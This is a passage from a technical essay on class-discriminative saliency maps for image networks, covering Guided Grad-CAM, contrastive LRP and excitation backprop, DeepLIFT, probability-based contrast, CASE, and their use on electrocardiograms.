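αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

The program adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

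L_c = max(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ, 0)

Without this last ReLU, the heat maps sometimes highlighted other classes. For VGG-16, the heat map is a 14 by 14 grid. The program enlarges it to the size of the photograph, interpolating between neighbouring values, and multiplies it pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map for the same class. A deconvnet map can replace the guided backpropagation map, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that it added artifacts.

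In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the stripes matter for predicting that kind of cat. The map does not establish that the network used them, because nearly all of its class information comes from the heat map. Let G_c be the guided map for class c. The finished map at pixel p is L_c(p) · G_c(p), and the guided maps for two classes A and B are almost equal, so

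(finished map for A) / (finished map for B) ≈ L_A(p) / L_B(p)

The right-hand side changes only gradually across the photograph, because neighbouring grid points are 16 pixels apart. The class therefore affects the finished map's 50,176 pixels through only 196 numbers.

Suppose the heat map has a value of 0.9 over the whole cat for "tiger cat" and 0.6 for "Persian cat", and the guided map has a value of 5 on a stripe and 1 on plain fur. Multiplying them gives 4.5 and 0.9 for "tiger cat", and 3 and 0.6 for "Persian cat". The stripe is five times as bright as the fur in both results, although stripes are hardly evidence for a Persian cat. One way to check this on a real network is to multiply the "tiger cat" heat map by the guided map for "boxer", the dog in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues show that the guided maps for the two classes are very similar, so the result should look almost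 the same as with the "tiger cat" guided map.

Guided Grad-CAM can therefore direct viewers' attention to the right animal, which fits the modest improvement in their answers. This works only when the Grad-CAM heat map moves as the target class changes, and Grad-CAM passed Williamson and colleagues' overlap test on only one of four networks.

### Subtracting the map for the other classes

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a probabilistic backward rule and a way to make it more class-specific. The rule treats the backward pass as a random walk that starts at the target class and steps down to one unit in each layer. The map shows the probability that the walk reaches each position. The probability of stepping to a unit is proportional to its activation multiplied by the connecting weight, with negative weights set to zero. This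 is the LRP rule described earlier, which makes maps for different classes converge.

To bring out the class, Zhang and colleagues add an imaginary opposite for each output, such as "non-elephant" for "elephant", whose weights are those of the original with the signs reversed. They subtract its map from the original:

contrastive map = P₀ (P₁ − P̄₁) P₂ ⋯ Pₙ₋₁

P₀ selects the class, P₁ holds the step probabilities for the top layer, P̄₁ holds those for the same weights with their signs reversed, and the remaining matrices belong to the lower layers. Suppose three units have activations of 2, 1 and 1, and their weights for "elephant" are 1, −1 and 1. The walk from "elephant" reaches them with probabilities 2/3, 0 and 1/3, and the walk from "non-elephant" reaches only the second unit. The difference is (2/3, −1, 1/3), so the unit with a negative weight for "elephant" now has a negative signal.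 Because every later step is linear, one backward pass from this difference gives the whole contrastive map. The program then sets negative values to zero.

On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, GoogLeNet's ordinary map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map picked out the elephant more clearly. The contrastive maps did poorly when Selvaraju and colleagues used them to draw boxes around ImageNet objects with VGG-16. The error rate for the top prediction was 70.92%, compared with 61.12% for the plain gradient and 56.51% for Grad-CAM. But a box has to enclose the whole object, and a map that marks only an elephant's distinguishing features may cover only part of the animal.

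Gu and colleagues applied the same idea to LRP maps at the pixels. If R is the map for the target and R′ is the map for its opposite, their contrastive LRP map is

max(R − R′, 0)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can be made more dependent on the class by computing one map, R, for the target class and another, R′, for its opposite, then subtracting R′ from R. The opposite can be built either by spreading the target's score evenly over all the other classes or by reversing the sign of the last layer's weights, as Zhang and colleagues do. LRP preserves the total relevance, so R and R′ have the same sum and need no rescaling before the subtraction.

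With VGG-16, ordinary LRP gave the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant", while both contrastive versions showed only the target animal, even in photographs of mixed herds. Gu and colleagues also measured how much the true class's score fell when they covered a 9-by-9 patch around the brightest point of its map. The table gives averages for the ImageNet validation images.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
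|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

Subtraction improved LRP on both networks, but only slightly on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. Gu and colleagues treat a large fall as a sign that a map is class-discriminative. But as with the occlusion maps, a method can do well by marking the main object for every class, and the measurement doesn't include changes in the other classes' scores.

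In another experiment, Gu and colleagues did compare several targets, using eight active units in VGG-16's first dense layer and a photograph that the network classified as a toyshop. LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight units, whereas the contrastive maps centred on different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a monkey. When they covered the patch chosen for one unit, that unit's activation often fell the most of the eight. They got similar results with other units and patch sizes. This is better evidence that subtraction recovers something specific to the target, although the targets were units rather than classes. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the contrastive maps are still similar for similar classes.

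### What subtraction leaves in place

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction makes the maps more sensitive to the class but doesn't remove the cause of the problem. The backward signals for different classes still converge as they move toward the input, and the contrastive map shows the small remaining difference between two nearly equal maps.

A two-pixel example shows how small the difference between two classes' maps can become. Suppose each layer passes two-thirds of a unit's relevance to the unit directly below it and one-third to that unit's neighbour. Class A starts with (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1). After three layers, their maps are (0.519, 0.481) and (0.481, 0.519), which would look almost the same on a screen. Subtracting B from A gives (0.037, −0.037). Removing the negative value and rescaling the rest gives a contrastive map for A of (1, 0), which marks only the first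 pixel. After 15 layers, the difference is about 0.00000007, close to the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, but rescaling would still make it appear bright.

In this example, even a small difference identifies the right pixel at any depth if the arithmetic is exact, and Zhang and colleagues' method largely avoids rounding errors by subtracting at the top of the network. The more serious problem is that some differences between classes shrink faster than others. A coarse difference in position, such as an elephant on the left and a zebra on the right, can persist through many convolutional layers because each layer mixes only neighbouring positions. A difference in how much each detail of the elephant matters may disappear much sooner.

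Sixt and colleagues found this pattern in another proposed repair, which applies the signed rule LRP-z in the dense layers and the convergent rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, replacing the trained weights with random ones changed the maps, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The fine structure stayed the same, much as in Guided Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the repair did not prevent convergence across the whole image, because the last convolutional layers work on a 7-by-7 grid, where a few 3-by-3 filters are enough to mix every position.

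They also predict that contrastive excitation backpropagation would become class-insensitive again in a network with more dense layers, because it introduces negative values only at the last dense layer, but they report no test of this. The zebra and elephant maps of Gu and colleagues are evidence against a strict version of the prediction, because VGG-16 has three dense layers and reversing only the last layer's weights was enough to separate the animals.

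None of these results transfers directly to guided backpropagation. Its backward ReLU is not linear, so propagating the difference between two signals backward does not give the difference between two maps. The first backward ReLU would delete the negative part of that difference. A program would have to compute both guided maps and then subtract one from the other. Gu and colleagues note that this requires rescaling the maps first, and that a single noisy pixel could distort the scale if it is the brightest.

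### Keeping the negative signals

Sixt and colleagues suggest sending negative relevance back through every layer, as DeepLIFT does. DeepLIFT replaces derivatives with finite differences and explains how far the class score differs from its value on the reference image. On the way down it keeps separate accounts of positive relevance r⁺ and negative relevance r⁻. For a unit whose activation is higher than on the reference image, the positive account in a convolutional or dense layer is

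new r⁺ = (positive weights) · r⁺ + (negative weights) · r⁻

A negative signal that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. If a unit receives 4 through a weight of 0.5 and −3 through a weight of −2, its positive relevance is 2 + 6 = 8. The 6 comes from the unit suppressing another unit that counts against the class. Guided backpropagation would delete the −3 before it reached the weight.

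Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange between positive and negative relevance matters by removing it from DeepLIFT, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The altered DeepLIFT was among the fastest methods to converge, while the original did not converge on any of their networks. The two versions differ only in how they combine the signs, so this is good evidence that the exchange prevents convergence.

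Including some negative relevance is not enough to make the maps depend on the class. LRP-α5β4 multiplies positive contributions by 5 and negative ones by 4, yet it still converged considerably on ResNet-50. Large enough multipliers stop the convergence but make the maps rather noisy. For guided backpropagation, keeping every negative signal means removing the backward ReLU, which leaves the plain gradient.

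### Explaining the probability instead of the score

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) argued that the usual starting point, the target class's score, is part of the problem. Suppose a feature with value 1 in a linear classifier contributes 0.2 to the score for class A and 0.5 to the score for class B. Adding 10 to both weights raises the feature's contribution to A from 0.2 to 10.2, but every probability stays the same because both scores rise by 10. Only the difference between the two contributions, −0.3, is unchanged.

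Wang and Wang therefore subtract the maps for all the other classes, weighted by how strongly each one competes on the image in question:

weighted contrast for t = (map for t) − Σ αₛ · (map for s), with αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ)

Here p is a class's probability and the sum runs over every class s except the target t. For the gradient, this takes no extra work. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · [∂Sₜ/∂x − Σ αₛ · ∂Sₛ/∂x]

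so the gradient of the probability is already the weighted contrast, multiplied by a constant that disappears in the display. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided the probability because it can rise merely when other scores fall. For someone who asks why the network chose one class over another, that competition is the thing to explain.

In an example from Wang and Wang, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for the correct species and 0.731 for "northern fulmar". Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. When they blurred the pixels with negative values in the Grad-CAM map for albatross, the albatross probability fell below 0.05. When they did the same with the weighted contrast map, it rose to 0.835 and the fulmar probability dropped to 0.002. The fulmar's weight in the contrast map is 0.731/0.779, or 0.94, so the map is nearly the albatross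 map minus the fulmar map, which leaves what separates the two birds and removes what they share. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* later repeated the work and extended it to a vision transformer.

The proof that contrast at the top carries through to the pixels applies only to linear backward rules, so it doesn't cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. The random-network calculation given earlier suggests that these two methods would gain little from such contrast. If two classes share all the probability, starting from the probability gives them exactly opposite signals. The plain gradient keeps these signals opposite down to the pixels. In a deconvnet, the first backward ReLU leaves them with a cosine similarity of 0, and each later one brings them closer together, just as it does for two unrelated classes. Starting from the probability therefore delays the convergence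 by only one ReLU, which makes little difference in a network with 15.

### CASE

CASE, the 2025 method of Williamson and colleagues, applies contrast to Grad-CAM in a different way. It first looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on validation images. It then calculates the gradient g of the target's score at the last convolutional layer and the average gradient ḡ for the three rivals, and removes from g whatever lies in the direction of ḡ:

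g′ = g − [(g · ḡ) / |ḡ|²] · ḡ

If g is (3, 1) and ḡ is (4, 4), the shared part is (2, 2) and g′ is (1, −1). Subtracting ḡ from g would give (−1, −3), which removes more than the two gradients share. The program uses g′ to weight the feature maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result. If g and ḡ pointed in the same direction, nothing would be left to display, but Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no case close to this.

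CASE's design makes the overlap test easier to pass. The test compares the maps for a network's top two predictions, which are often classes the network confuses. When the second class is one of the three rivals, CASE has already removed part of what the two maps would share.

Williamson and colleagues also covered the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On ConvNeXt, the average fall was 0.205 for CASE and 0.192 for Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG, the fall for CASE was 0.132, significantly less than for LayerCAM (0.154) and ScoreCAM (0.147). They write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but its fall in their table is smaller, at 0.102. They argue that the features that distinguish two classes are not always the ones that affect confidence most. This is reasonable, since covering a dog's head removes evidence for every breed at once.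 Measuring the change in the gap between the two classes' scores would test whether CASE finds the features that distinguish them.

The choice of rivals also limits what CASE can show. CASE takes the rivals from the network's typical errors, not from the image, so the rivals for "pomeranian" would probably be other small dogs, even in a photograph where the real competitor is a tennis ball. Wang and Wang's weights would pick out the ball.

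### How people use guided backpropagation now

Guided backpropagation remains in use, especially in medicine. Gotkowski, Bucher and colleagues (2020) presented a library in *M3D-CAM* that adds it, along with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, to a medical imaging network with a single line of code. They warn that guided backpropagation's maps are precise to the pixel but "neither class nor layer discriminant".

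Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) used the same three methods on electrocardiograms in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome have an extra electrical pathway between the upper and lower chambers of the heart, which doctors must locate before they can destroy it with a catheter. Ragonesi and colleagues trained a network to place the pathway in one of 24 regions, using 8,842 electrocardiograms simulated from a virtual model of one healthy person's heart. Each recording has 12 leads, or views of the heart's electrical activity, with 200 time steps per lead. The network they chose to explain was right 95.03% of the time.

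All three methods highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike of each heartbeat, and the delta wave, a slurred start to the spike typical of the syndrome. This agrees with medical knowledge, but the recordings had been cut to the part containing the QRS complex, so the maps had little else to highlight. Ragonesi and colleagues also summed the absolute Guided Grad-CAM values in each lead over all correctly classified recordings and divided each sum by the total for all leads. By this measure, lead V2 was the most important. In an earlier study of the same simulated data, V2 was also the lead whose QRS complex varied most with the position of the pathway.

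That agreement has two possible explanations. The network may rely on V2 because it is the most informative lead, or the guided factor may favour V2 whichever region is the target, because V2's waveform has more of the sharp features that the filters pass. Ragonesi and colleagues suggest training smaller networks on the few top-ranked leads. This would help to decide between the explanations, because accuracy should not drop much if those leads contain the information.

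Ragonesi and colleagues state that guided backpropagation does not inherently focus on any class. They made maps only for correctly classified recordings, and in their main results they did not change the target class or test random weights. Their maps may behave differently from maps of photographs because their network has only three ReLUs. The random-network calculation gives unrelated deconvnet signals a similarity of about 0.60 after three backward ReLUs, compared with 0.92 for VGG-16. The network's filters also move one step at a time, so the Grad-CAM factor has a value for every lead and time step and needs no enlarging. Guided Grad-CAM may therefore contain finer class information here than in a photograph.

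The network's errors suggest comparing the maps for neighbouring regions. It misclassified 44 test recordings, mostly with pathways near the border between regions, and in 39 of them the correct region had the second-highest probability. A doctor deciding where to place the catheter would want to know what favoured one region over its neighbour. Making a second map for the neighbouring region takes one more backward pass, but if the two maps match, neither shows this.

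Other uses of the maps do not depend on the class. A guided backpropagation map can help outline the main object in a photograph, or show which parts of a signal get through a network's early filters. If the delta wave were missing from every map, a developer would have reason to check whether those filters respond to it. The maps can also show that two networks have learned different filters, as they did when Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained on different tasks.
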